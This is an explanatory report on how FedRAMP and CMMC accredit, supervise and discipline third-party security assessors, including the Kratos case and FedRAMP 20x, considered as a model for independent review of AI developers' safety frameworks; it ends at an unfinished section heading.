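# FedRAMP and CMMC third-party assessors as models for reviewing AI safety frameworks

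## What is an accredited third-party assessor, and why consider one for AI?

A third-party assessor is a firm, separate from both the company under review and its customer, that checks whether the company meets a stated requirement. The assessor is accredited if another organization, called an accreditation body, has formally found it competent and impartial. The arrangement is common in building inspection and forensic examination. The US government also uses it for cybersecurity in two programmes. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that agencies buy, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defense contractors.

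The same arrangement might work for artificial intelligence. An agency buying an AI system may receive the developer's AI safety framework, a written policy that states which severe risks the company tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches them. From outside the company, the agency cannot easily tell whether the tests were run as described, whether they would have caught a dangerous ability, or whether the safeguards hold up under attack, so it has to decide whose check to rely on.

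AI safety frameworks typically have two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. First, the developer tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold tied to severe harm, such as substantial help with building biological or nuclear weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The developer's own teams carry out both stages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a U.S. Commerce Department office, also tests frontier models (the most capable ones), partly under agreements with their developers.

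### Three possible checkers

An AI developer could check itself, or the government or an outside firm could check it. The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020) defines a first-party check as one done by the organization that provides the thing under review or is itself under review. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, and a third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it.

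These definitions depend on who controls the check and what interest they have in the product. An outside consultant who runs an internal audit under the company's direction is therefore still doing a first-party check. A government that buys the product is a second party, and ISO's examples of second parties include central procurement offices and some regulators. By this reading, a CAISI test of a model that federal agencies use would be a second-party check, regardless of the testers' expertise.

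The developer's staff know the system best, and the Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to their work, never a replacement. But an agency that relies only on the developer's staff has no independent check on the seller's claims. Government testers work for the buyer and may have classified knowledge about weapons that a company lacks. Their difficulty is capacity, because the government would need enough specialists to review every supplier itself. An outside firm can supply those specialists and use the same skills to assess one developer after another.

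An assessor's weak point is its financial dependence on the company it assesses, since under FedRAMP the cloud provider hires its own assessor. ISO distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organization's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can therefore be independent of its client but not impartial, if it wants to please the client.

### FedRAMP and CMMC in outline

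FedRAMP sets the security review for cloud services that federal agencies use. It dates from 2011, and Congress authorized it in late 2022, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, launched a more automated track called FedRAMP 20x in spring 2025 and estimated that approvals then took about five weeks, compared with more than a year on average in 2024. In mid-2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace showed 557 certified services, with a separate figure of 37 for 20x. According to a FedRAMP notice (2026), the programme tested in July 2026 whether providers answer urgent security messages; 652 cloud offerings responded and 10 failed, and FedRAMP began steps toward revoking the certification of those 10. The marketplace and test counts do not match, but they suggest the programme has between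 550 and 670 services.

CMMC is the Pentagon's programme for verifying that contractors protect government information on their own systems. The *About CMMC* page of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) describes two levels that now apply. Level 1 covers nonpublic contract information and has 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements and covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that law or policy requires the holder to protect. A contractor must have the right level to win a contract, and the requirement also applies to subcontractors who receive the information. The first phase began on November 10, 2025 and relies on self-assessment. The second phase was to require outside assessment a year later, but the department suspended that phase on July 13, 2026.

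### The chain of trust

An agency that relies on an outside firm needs some reason to believe that firm. FedRAMP and CMMC both provide one through a chain of organizations, each vouching for something different.

The chain starts with a requirement, which ISO defines as a stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. ISO uses the term "scheme owner" for the body that writes the requirement, keeps it current and sets out how to check against it. FedRAMP plays this role for cloud services, and the Pentagon plays it for CMMC. The Pentagon takes the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2 from NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

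An accreditation body then examines the firms that want to do the checking. For FedRAMP, this is the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), which must accredit a firm before FedRAMP will recognize it. For CMMC, it is the Cyber AB, a private nonprofit under contract to the Pentagon. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accreditation Body* section allows only one such body for CMMC at a time.

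The accredited firm assesses the company. FedRAMP long called these firms third-party assessment organizations, or 3PAOs. FedRAMP (2026) now prefers "independent assessor", partly because the old label caused confusion when the same firms sold advice to other customers. A2LA still uses 3PAO. CMMC calls its equivalent firms CMMC third-party assessment organizations, or C3PAOs.

The final step is deciding what the findings mean, and the two programmes differ in who does this. Under FedRAMP, the firm reports its findings, FedRAMP acts as final assessor and certifies the service, and each agency then decides whether to use it. Under CMMC, a C3PAO both assesses the contractor and issues the certificate, so a private firm's conclusion can determine whether a company meets a condition of contract award.

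| Link in the chain | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2, with outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirement | FedRAMP | The Pentagon, using NIST SP 800-171 |
| Accredits the assessor | A2LA | Cyber AB |
| Assesses the company | 3PAO, now "independent assessor" | C3PAO |
| Decides on the result | FedRAMP certifies; each agency authorizes use | C3PAO issues the certificate |

Other accreditation bodies check the accreditor. The CMMC rule requires its accreditation body to pass a peer assessment by members of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) has since replaced both that organization and the International Accreditation Forum. It began work on January 1, 2026, but the CMMC rule still named the two older bodies in July 2026.

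AI safety frameworks lack a common standard for assessors to apply. Each developer writes its own thresholds and chooses its own tests. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities are lacking, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare. It also says few outside organizations can do the work rigorously and securely. Before an accreditation body could examine such firms, it would have to decide what skills they need.

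### Accreditation, certification and authorization

People use these three words loosely, and the difference matters to anyone relying on the result.

Accreditation is a formal finding that a firm is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of checking. It is not a judgment of any product the firm has assessed, and the accreditor must stop the firm from implying that it is. Certification is a third party's statement that a product, service or organization has met a requirement. *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains that certifiers receive accreditation and grant certification to their clients. ISO cautions that a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee.

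An agency official who grants an authorization to operate (ATO) accepts the risk of running a particular system for a particular purpose. Two agencies can read the same assessment and reasonably disagree about whether to authorize the system, because one wants to host public web pages and the other wants to store medical records.

FedRAMP's own usage has made this confusing. Until May 4, 2026, FedRAMP called its approval of a cloud service a "FedRAMP Authorization", the word agencies use for their own decisions. Its change log records the switch to "FedRAMP Certification" on that date, though the statute keeps the older word. The new term is clearer but does not quite match ISO's usage, which reserves "certification" for third parties. FedRAMP is a government office acting for government buyers, so it looks more like a second party that draws on a third party's work. A CMMC certificate from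 a C3PAO does fit the ISO definition.

For AI, accreditation would mean that an accreditation body had found a firm competent to judge certain work, such as tests for biological weapons capability. Certification would mean that the firm had found that a developer was following its own framework. Authorization would mean that an agency official had accepted the risk of using the model for a particular purpose. Even together, these three might not establish that the model is safe, because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework.

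### What the standards require of assessors

Both programmes accredit assessors under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The third edition (ISO, 2026) defines inspection as examining an item and determining whether it conforms with detailed requirements or, on the basis of professional judgement, with general ones. The item can be a physical object, a process, a work procedure or a service, and inspection can begin at the design stage. This definition does not exclude AI safety frameworks. A promise to release a model only when the remaining risk is acceptable is a general requirement, so assessing it would take professional judgement, but the definition does not establish how much confidence that judgement would deserve.

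*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a clause-by-clause comparison by Australia's National Association of Testing Authorities, shows what the standard requires for impartiality. An inspection body must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work. It must monitor threats to its impartiality, including those from its employees' relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. It may not pay inspectors in a way that influences their results. These clauses govern how the firm behaves once it has a client, but they allow that client to be the company it inspects.

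The competence rules require inspectors to know the technology, how people use it, which defects can occur and how much a given deviation matters. New inspectors work under a mentor, and the firm must observe each inspector on the job unless it has other good evidence that the inspector is still competent. Decades of incidents help cybersecurity assessors identify possible defects, but assessors of frontier models would have a much shorter record.

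Before accepting a job, the inspection body must make sure that the requirement is adequately defined, documented and understood, and that it has the means to check it. It must also have a way to verify information from the client. It should use standard methods. If it has to use a non-standard method, it must document the method and validate it, which means confirming that it suits the intended use. Few standard methods exist for testing dangerous AI capabilities, so an accredited AI assessor would probably have to validate most of its methods itself.

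A company that disputes a result can appeal. The inspection body must publish a description of its appeals process, and people who had no part in the original decision must make or approve the ruling. The standard also requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential unless the client has made it public or agreed to its release, or the law requires disclosure. Accreditation alone would therefore not make an assessor's findings about an AI developer public. A separate rule or contract would have to require that.

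### What the standards require of accreditation bodies

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17011, governs the accreditors (ISO, 2017). Under it, an accreditation body may not carry out inspections or certifications itself or advise the firms it accredits. The people who decide on an accreditation must be different from those who did the assessment. Outside groups have a say in safeguarding impartiality, but no single group may predominate.

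Each firm must also give the accreditor access to its records, premises and staff, and let the accreditor watch it at work. Where applicable, the firm's contracts must require clients to admit the accreditor's team to their sites. An accreditation cycle lasts at most five years, and the accreditor must assess a sample of the firm's activities at least every two years. If the accreditor finds evidence of fraud or deliberate concealment, it must start proceedings to withdraw the accreditation. Firms can appeal against adverse decisions.

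Accreditation provides only limited evidence about a firm's work because it relies on sampling. An accreditor looks at how the firm trains its people and watches some of its inspections, then infers that the rest are sound. It does not redo the firm's work on any particular cloud service or contractor.

### AI tools in the 2026 edition

ISO published the new edition of 17020 in March 2026, replacing the 2012 edition. It reduces three categories of independence to two, type A and non-A, and places more weight on managing risk. It also addresses AI explicitly, whereas A2LA describes the old edition as largely neutral on digital tools. According to NATA, an inspection body that uses technology such as AI or remote inspection must ensure that the tool is suitable, protect the integrity and security of the data, and maintain the hardware and software. Its written methods must cover AI-generated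 results and activities where an inspector's judgement may rely on technology. It must also validate the systems that process inspection data, and validate any changes to them before use.

These clauses cover inspectors' use of AI. They don't help with inspecting an AI model, and an assessor could satisfy all of them without knowing anything about frontier risks. FedRAMP's 2026 rules are stricter on one point, because they bar using generative AI output as a factual record of a system's state.

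Accredited firms have three years to move to the new edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, guidance from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body. A2LA already lists both editions among its requirements for FedRAMP assessors. But the CMMC rule specifically cites the 2012 edition, so the new provisions on AI tools will not become part of that rule until the Pentagon amends it. If the transition period ends before then, the rule will require C3PAOs to be accredited under an edition that accreditors elsewhere have retired.

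## How does a firm become a FedRAMP assessor, and who supervises it?

A firm that wants to assess cloud services for FedRAMP answers to two organizations. A2LA examines whether the firm is competent and properly run. FedRAMP then decides whether to recognize the firm, which means accepting its work, and can withdraw that recognition later.

FedRAMP's rules allow it to employ its own assessors for a few priority services. According to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*, the program relies on outside firms because they can add capacity as industry demand grows, and because the cloud provider pays for the initial assessment instead of the taxpayer.

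### From application to recognition

The firm starts in A2LA's Cybersecurity Inspection Body Program, which is not specific to FedRAMP. It chooses which standards it wants to be accredited to check against, such as NIST's security requirements, health-privacy rules or the payment card industry's standard. A2LA then assesses the firm against ISO/IEC 17020 and the technical requirements for that work.

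The firm must hold this accreditation for at least a year before FedRAMP will consider it, so the whole route takes more than a year. A2LA (2018) explained that the firm's management system needs time to mature and that the firm needs to show experience with a similar compliance scheme. After the wait, A2LA can judge the firm partly on its past work, not only on its written procedures.

For FedRAMP work, the firm must also meet R311, a set of FedRAMP-specific requirements that A2LA publishes and enforces. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection of every kind, so it doesn't specify who should be on a cloud security team or what they should know. R311 specifies both and also requires a practical test.

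BCR Cyber, formerly Baltimore Cyber Range, runs the test. A2LA describes it as a four-hour exercise in a simulated cloud environment. The team gets a shortened security plan and checks 20 security controls, which are individual safeguards such as limits on who can log in. It examines documents, tests the system and interviews staff to find which controls are set up wrongly. Passing shows that a team can do the basic work, though four hours on 20 controls is far easier than assessing a large commercial cloud service.

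If A2LA is satisfied, it recommends the firm to FedRAMP. FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide*, a training script that predates the 2026 rules, describes the remaining steps. FedRAMP may ask for more evidence before it approves or rejects the recommendation. An approved firm attends a kickoff meeting, and its staff attest in writing that they know FedRAMP and federal information security law. Its assessment teams must also pass the BCR Cyber exercise. FedRAMP then lists the firm on its public marketplace.

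Under its current recognition rules, which took effect on July 4, 2026, FedRAMP cannot accept an assessment from a firm it has not recognized (FedRAMP, 2026). A2LA accreditation alone is therefore not enough.

### Who may do the work

A full assessment team has at least three people: a senior assessor, a junior assessor and a penetration tester, who tries to break into the system with the provider's permission. A2LA clarified in 2023 that two people are enough for some smaller jobs, such as the readiness review that can precede a full assessment.

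FedRAMP and A2LA later proposed changes to the qualifications for each role. The proposal that FedRAMP published would require the following:

| Role | Experience | Professional certifications |
|---|---|---|
| Senior assessor | Five years of auditing or assessment | Two, including at least one from a more advanced list |
| Penetration tester | Two years of penetration testing | One |
| Junior assessor | No minimum stated | None; works under a senior assessor |

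Under the staffing criteria FedRAMP and A2LA proposed for R311, the senior assessor would be responsible for the quality of the whole report. Penetration testers would take a new individual exam, with written questions and a live test on a network of several servers. Every team member would complete 24 hours of training a year, down from 32. These criteria may not be the ones that now apply, because the 2026 rules require firms to follow the latest version of R311 but do not repeat its staffing criteria.

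The proposal responded to two complaints. FedRAMP said assessors kept submitting work with poor documentation and inaccurate or incomplete testing, which led to repeated resubmissions. The assessors said training junior staff cost too much. As a compromise, the proposal added an exam for penetration testers but dropped certifications for junior staff and cut training hours. FedRAMP justified the cuts mainly by cost and flexibility, and expected more focused training to make up for them.

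FedRAMP and A2LA also began reviewing individual assessment reports to check that the staff who did the work were qualified, according to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Requires 3PAO Assessment Teams to Complete A2LA Requirements*. A firm could not get around the qualification requirements by mixing qualified and unqualified people on one team. Under the 2026 rules, any work by unqualified staff is invalid for FedRAMP purposes.

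R311 can rely on existing cybersecurity certifications. A scheme for AI safety frameworks would have to define equivalent evidence of competence for work such as testing models for biological weapons capability.

The 2022 law that authorized FedRAMP also requires assessors to report any foreign interest, influence or control every year, and to report a change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. FedRAMP learns from these reports who owns or influences the firms that will see how government cloud services are defended. The recognition rules don't limit foreign ownership or state what level of foreign control would disqualify a firm.

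### Keeping recognition

A2LA carries out a surveillance assessment of each firm every year and a full reassessment at least every two years. ISO/IEC 17011 allows a longer, five-year cycle. The 2026 rules keep the intervals given in FedRAMP's older training script. The script required the full reassessment to be on site. The new rule does not mention location, although a FedRAMP overview still describes an on-site visit.

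If A2LA finds a fault, the firm has 75 days to correct it. After that, A2LA reports the firm's status to FedRAMP, which marks the firm "In Remediation" on the marketplace and requires a corrective action plan. If the accreditation lapses, FedRAMP removes the firm's recognition as soon as A2LA notifies it.

The 2026 rules add a requirement that a recognized firm complete at least two assessments every two years. In a notice that February, FedRAMP (2026) explained that some companies had paid for accreditation only so they could sell advice. Accreditation doesn't test a firm's ability to advise, so these companies were using it to suggest a skill nobody had checked. FedRAMP had first proposed three assessments and reduced the number after public comment.

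The two-year period for completing two assessments started no earlier than June 2026, so no firm should lose recognition under this rule before mid-2028. FedRAMP will warn a firm when it has six months left, and the firm can keep its status if FedRAMP accepts its plan to catch up. The rule will remove firms that never assess anyone, but a firm can meet it with little practice.

The marketplace lists the recognized assessors, but its headline totals count only cloud services, not assessors. The work is probably concentrated in a few firms. Schellman (2026), one of the assessors, announced in April that it was the first to assess 200 offerings on the marketplace, which has listed a total of 557 certified services. The two figures may not cover the same services, but Schellman has clearly reviewed a large share of the market.

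### One assessment, from plan to report

When a cloud provider hires the firm, what the firm must produce depends on who sponsors the provider's certification. On the older agency route, a federal agency that wants the service sponsors the certification. With a Program Certification, FedRAMP acts as the sponsor and completes the official assessment itself.

On the agency route, the firm first writes a security assessment plan. The firm and the provider agree on how to test the system and on the rules of engagement, which limit the simulated attacks. The firm then checks the provider's controls through observation, interviews and manual tests. It also scans the system for known vulnerabilities.

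The penetration test goes further, because the tester tries to use weaknesses to get in. FedRAMP's training requirements list six lines of attack to consider:

- from outside, against the provider's corporate network
- from outside, against the cloud service itself
- from a customer's account into the provider's management system
- from one customer's account into another's
- through a mobile app
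- through software that runs on the customer's side

The firm writes a security assessment report that includes the result of each test, a table of the remaining risks, the penetration test report, the scan data and the supporting evidence. The firm also recommends whether the agency should authorize the service. FedRAMP does not want the firm to hedge this recommendation, and its older procedures made a conditional recommendation grounds for discipline.

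Program Certification no longer involves a separate plan or report, and the assessor makes no overall recommendation, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. For each requirement, the assessor instead determines whether the provider did what it documented (verification) and whether the measure works (validation). FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) gives the example of a firewall, where someone has to confirm both that it is configured to block traffic and that it actually does so. Assessors must examine the technology directly, including the code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents and screenshots alone.

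The assessor then writes a summary of its process and findings for each requirement, and an overall summary that includes any failures and disputes. The provider adds these to the package that FedRAMP and agencies read. Providers may change how the summaries are presented but not what they mean, and the assessor must check that the meaning hasn't changed. FedRAMP expects the summaries to cover what the assessor examined, what evidence supported each result, and which risks matter to a potential customer.

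Both approaches were in use in late 2026. The traditional track is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls. Providers on that track could adopt the new assessment rules from July 2026 but did not have to until 2027. An agency sponsor can still ask for the traditional plan and report, and the firm must then satisfy both the agency and FedRAMP.

Certified services generally need a new assessment every year. On the Rev5 track, FedRAMP specifies which controls the assessor must check annually, and the assessor must check the rest at least once every three years. The next assessment automatically includes any control with a negative finding. For the two highest classes of service, the annual list includes independent penetration testing and red team exercises, which are broader simulated attacks.

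### What FedRAMP does with poor work

FedRAMP judges assessors against seven performance standards. A firm must submit complete documents the first time, write them clearly, follow FedRAMP's format and deliver on schedule. It must also test accurately and completely, not let the provider's demands influence its findings, and keep a reliable record of who has handled the evidence. A reviewer can check the first four by reading the documents, but will find it much harder to tell from them whether the firm tested accurately or gave in to the provider's demands.

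FedRAMP's older training script sets out three stages of discipline:

| Stage | What leads to it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Minor faults, such as incomplete testing or poor documents | FedRAMP meets the firm, which has 10 business days to submit an internal corrective action plan |
| In Remediation | Repeated faults, a conditional recommendation or failure to complete the earlier plan | FedRAMP notifies the firm's client, labels the firm on the marketplace and pauses the related review; the firm has 10 business days to submit a formal plan |
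| Revoked | Severe faults or failure to complete the formal plan | FedRAMP removes the firm from the marketplace and stops accepting its assessments |

FedRAMP has separate penalties for using unqualified staff. It rejects the work, requires qualified people to redo it, and accepts nothing new from the firm until the FedRAMP director approves a corrective plan. A second instance puts the firm in remediation.

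Previously, after a revocation, a firm had to return to A2LA's entry programme and perform well for a year before reapplying. The 2026 rules require it to meet A2LA's conditions for re-entry, which may take a long time. A second revocation is permanent.

The 2026 rules keep corrective action plans, the remediation label and revocation, but they no longer set out the same sequence or the 10-day deadlines. For some breaches, they let FedRAMP choose between a meeting, a corrective plan and revocation. FedRAMP can therefore respond to a serious failure more quickly, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it has treated two firms alike.

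These penalties also affect the firm's clients. A provider can lose time because its assessor is in remediation over another client's assessment. This gives providers a reason to choose careful firms, but it could also make FedRAMP reluctant to act against a large one. Revoking recognition from a firm with as many clients as Schellman would leave many providers looking for a new assessor at once.

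### The Kratos case

The known disciplinary case involves Kratos, which assessed Microsoft's GCC High, a suite of cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reconstructed it from internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

Microsoft first hired the assessor Coalfire, then replaced it with Kratos. When FedRAMP began its own review in 2020, it asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft supplied only part of what the reviewers wanted. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both assessors had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos had nonetheless officially recommended the service.

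FedRAMP believed Kratos should be pushing Microsoft harder and placed the firm on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. It stands by its assessment, says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. ProPublica did not report any further penalty.

The plan did not resolve the problem with GCC High. FedRAMP ended its review in October 2023 after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, still without the diagrams. A new team resumed the review in 2024 and also lacked confidence in the product's security. FedRAMP authorized it that December anyway, largely because agencies were already using it.

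John Bergin, Microsoft's representative in the talks, argued that FedRAMP should not be redoing the assessment. FedRAMP approves the assessors, so in his view it should accept their answers or take its complaints to them. He has a point about efficiency, because accredited assessors save the government little effort if it has to repeat their work. But accreditation can't guarantee that a particular report is right, especially if the client withheld information.

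The law also gives FedRAMP more responsibility than Bergin's argument implies. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that the original 2011 policy relied on third-party assessment by default. The 2022 law made FedRAMP responsible and allowed it to get help from assessors, and a 2024 White House memo took the same approach.

### What the two supervisors can and cannot see

A2LA sees a firm's procedures and a sample of its work. FedRAMP sees the firm's finished assessments and those of its competitors, so it can notice when one firm's work is consistently worse. A firm can lose its FedRAMP recognition for poor reports or its A2LA accreditation for poor procedures, even if it does well on the other measure.

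A2LA and FedRAMP also share some of their findings. A2LA tells FedRAMP when a firm misses its 75-day deadline or loses its accreditation. Under the older procedures, FedRAMP gave A2LA a firm's internal corrective plan at A2LA's next assessment of the firm, so with annual assessments, A2LA might not see the plan for months.

The larger gap is that the recognition rules do not require either organization to repeat the firm's tests, so both could accept a report that is complete, clear and on time but wrong. In the GCC High case, FedRAMP's reviewers became suspicious because a diagram was missing, which is easier to notice than a badly performed test.

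A provider that wants a rigorous assessor, or an agency deciding how far to trust a report, has little public evidence to go on. The marketplace labels a firm that is in remediation, but under the older procedures a revoked firm's page disappeared. FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) requires assessors to publish a description of their business, their contact details and the services they offer. They may add praise from customers, but they don't have to disclose past corrective plans or rejected work.

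FedRAMP's capacity is also limited. ProPublica reported that it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Under the 2026 rules, this small staff has more to decide because assessors no longer make an overall recommendation for Program Certification. The General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. On that view, agencies must make that judgement themselves, but ProPublica found that many lack the staff to review the evidence thoroughly.

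## How does one FedRAMP review serve many agencies?

A cloud service usually works the same way for every agency that buys it, so FedRAMP has one assessor examine it in depth and shares the results. This principle is usually called "authorize once, use many", which is slightly misleading because the agencies share only the assessment. Each agency still issues its own authorization to operate (ATO).

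### The presumption of adequacy

The FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022 made this principle law. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, an agency must presume that the assessment in a service's FedRAMP package is adequate for its own ATO. Before starting a new FedRAMP review, the agency must check whether the service already has approval and, if so, use the existing assessment as far as practicable.

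An agency can overcome the presumption by showing a "demonstrable need" for stricter requirements, or by finding that the package is "wholly or substantially deficient" and recording its reasons. A law enforcement agency might, for example, need unusually strict limits on who can see informants' names. An agency that just prefers its own security questionnaire would have a weaker case.

Memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), gives agencies instructions for applying the Act. Young was then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum limits the presumption to the level of harm that the review considered. Federal standards rate the harm from a security failure as low, moderate or high, so an agency can rely on a moderate-level review for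 low and moderate uses but not for high ones. The presumption also lasts only while the provider keeps meeting FedRAMP's ongoing requirements.

Current rules from FedRAMP (2026) limit the paperwork an agency can demand from a certified provider. An agency may ask the provider to clarify its documents, but it may demand further material only if the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The same test applies if an agency wants to insist on the older Rev5 track or on 20x.

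As printed in March 2026, the U.S. Code repeals the Act's provisions on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment. FedRAMP could continue after that, since OMB created it by memorandum in 2011 and ran it for 11 years without a statute. But agencies would no longer have a statutory duty to presume that an assessment is adequate. That duty would rest on M-24-15, which a later OMB director could replace without Congress.

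### Why each agency still issues its own ATO

The shared review covers the provider's side of the service. The agency decides what data to put in it, who gets an account, which settings to use and which other systems to connect. A well-built service can still leak information if the agency gives too many people access.

An agency reusing a FedRAMP review would typically go through these steps:

1. Find the service on the marketplace and obtain its package.
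2. Read the assessor's findings and compare the remaining risks with the planned use.
3. Review the provider's secure configuration guide and set the relevant options.
4. Issue an ATO for the agency's own system, including its use of the cloud service.
5. Send FedRAMP a copy of the ATO letter.

According to FedRAMP, many people inside and outside government wrongly believed that a "FedRAMP authorization" accepted the risk on behalf of the whole government. FedRAMP switched to the term "FedRAMP Certification" partly for that reason. The new term has some support in the law, because the U.S. Code defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a service has completed the process.

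### The end of the Joint Authorization Board

FedRAMP long offered two ways to arrange the first full review. A provider could find an agency sponsor or apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. The board reviewed selected services and gave them a provisional ATO that other agencies could rely on.

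The Act replaced this board with a FedRAMP Board of up to seven federal officials. The new board sets requirements but does not normally approve individual services. M-24-15 created program authorization, now called Program Certification, for services without an agency sponsor.

The changeover went badly. FedRAMP (2025) reports that the old board shut down unexpectedly for nearly a year, and that FedRAMP had to build the replacement from scratch with less money. Nearly 90 services were waiting for a decision when fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024. A new provider might not find a sponsor, and one that did could expect the whole process to take two or three years.

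Sponsors were scarce partly because the first agency does most of the work and later agencies get the benefit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, collected cost estimates in *Cloud Security* (GAO, 2024). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored between 2020 and 2022, or roughly $10 million in total. A smaller agency may reasonably prefer to wait for another agency to sponsor a service first.

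### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP 20x removes the need for a sponsor and changes the evidence a provider supplies. Providers on the traditional track wrote long descriptions of their security controls, while those on 20x measure outcomes against a set of Key Security Indicators, using automated evidence where possible. A provider might run a daily script that reads every account's login settings and reports how many accounts use phishing-resistant login. Agencies can then see recent results instead of a description written months earlier.

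The 2026 rules also replace the three levels of harm with four certification classes:

| Class | Closest older level | Position on 20x in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | Seven certified |
| B | Low | 12 pilot certifications, none under the full rules |
| C | Moderate | One under the full rules, plus over a dozen pilot certifications |
| D | High | None |

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the first service with full Class C certification was from Perplexity, an AI search company. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot Class C certification, and nearly 100 products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic. Agencies are therefore already using this system to buy AI products, but FedRAMP assesses the products' security as cloud services, not whether the models have dangerous abilities.

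20x will eventually replace the older Rev5 track. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets June 11, 2027 as the last date for new Rev5 applications. Existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

Even with automation, FedRAMP still expects assessors to do their usual verification and validation for Classes B, C and D. 360 Advanced (2026), an accredited firm, announced that it had assessed the first full Class C service. From January 2027, the yearly assessment must cover every Key Security Indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

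Assessors now do some of their work by checking measurements instead of reading documents. In the login example, the script might run perfectly every day but leave out emergency administrator accounts, the ones an attacker would most like to control. An assessor has to find out what the script covers and whether its result supports the provider's claim. A separate rule from FedRAMP (2026) keeps the provider responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, including information that an assessor supplied.

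Class A gives agencies a limited way to try a service earlier. They should not authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless its provider is actively seeking a higher class.

M-24-15 would extend reuse beyond government reviews. It directs FedRAMP to accept some widely recognized commercial security certifications, mainly for low-risk services, so that a provider does not pay twice for similar tests.

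### What sharing a review saves

Suppose ten agencies want the same service. GAO found that most agencies' estimates of the cost of sponsoring a service fell between $69,000 and $400,000, so this example uses $200,000 for a full government review. It uses $20,000 for an agency's short review of an existing package, a figure chosen only for illustration. One provider reported paying its assessor about $367,000.

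| Cost | Ten separate reviews | One full review and ten short ones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outside assessor, paid by the provider | $3,670,000 | $367,000 |
| Full government review | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Short agency reviews | $0 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,670,000** | **$767,000** |

Sharing one review saves about $4.9 million, or 86%. The provider gets about two-thirds of the saving because it hires one assessor instead of ten, and the government gets the remaining $1.6 million.

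The result does not depend much on the assumed cost of a short review. If each one cost $100,000, sharing would still save 72%. The saving disappears only when a short review costs more than about $510,000, nearly as much as starting again. The savings do depend on other agencies using the package. With a single agency, the shared approach costs slightly more, because that agency pays for a short review on top of the full one.

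The example probably overstates the saving, because even without FedRAMP a sensible provider would show the second agency some of the evidence it had prepared for the first. The cost data are also poor. GAO found that agencies counted different things. The Small Business Administration estimated that sponsoring a service cost $18,000, less than the example assumes for a short review, while one Treasury estimate was $706,000. Providers' total costs ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, partly because some included upgrades to their systems. The example omits those upgrades because a provider would mostly pay for them once under either approach.

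### How much agencies reuse reviews

Reuse grew quickly in the programme's first decade. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) surveyed 24 large agencies and found that their use of FedRAMP authorizations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. According to a later GAO report, the number had reached 1,478 by April 2023, when 300 services had FedRAMP approval.

That comes to about five agency authorizations per service, including those of the original sponsors. With five agencies instead of ten, the worked example would save about 76%. But use varied widely among agencies. Six of the 24 used at least 100 authorizations each, and 13 used fewer than 50.

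FedRAMP reported 350 new reuse ATOs in fiscal year 2025. It also approved 131 services on the Rev5 track and 13 in the first 20x pilot, compared with a little over 350 services in its first 13 years. FedRAMP has cut its final review to under 30 days.

Reviews got faster partly because the FedRAMP Board let reviewers stop trying to remove all risk before approval and check only that agencies had enough information to judge the risk. The 30 days exclude the time a provider spends preparing for and undergoing its assessment.

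More recent reuse is harder to measure from outside. In July 2026, FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures on its public marketplace. It says agencies have widely used products from the 20x pilot, but Will reported that it admits it lacks the data to show this on the marketplace. The number of certified services indicates how many reviews are available for reuse but doesn't measure how many agencies rely on each one.

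### Agencies that went around the programme

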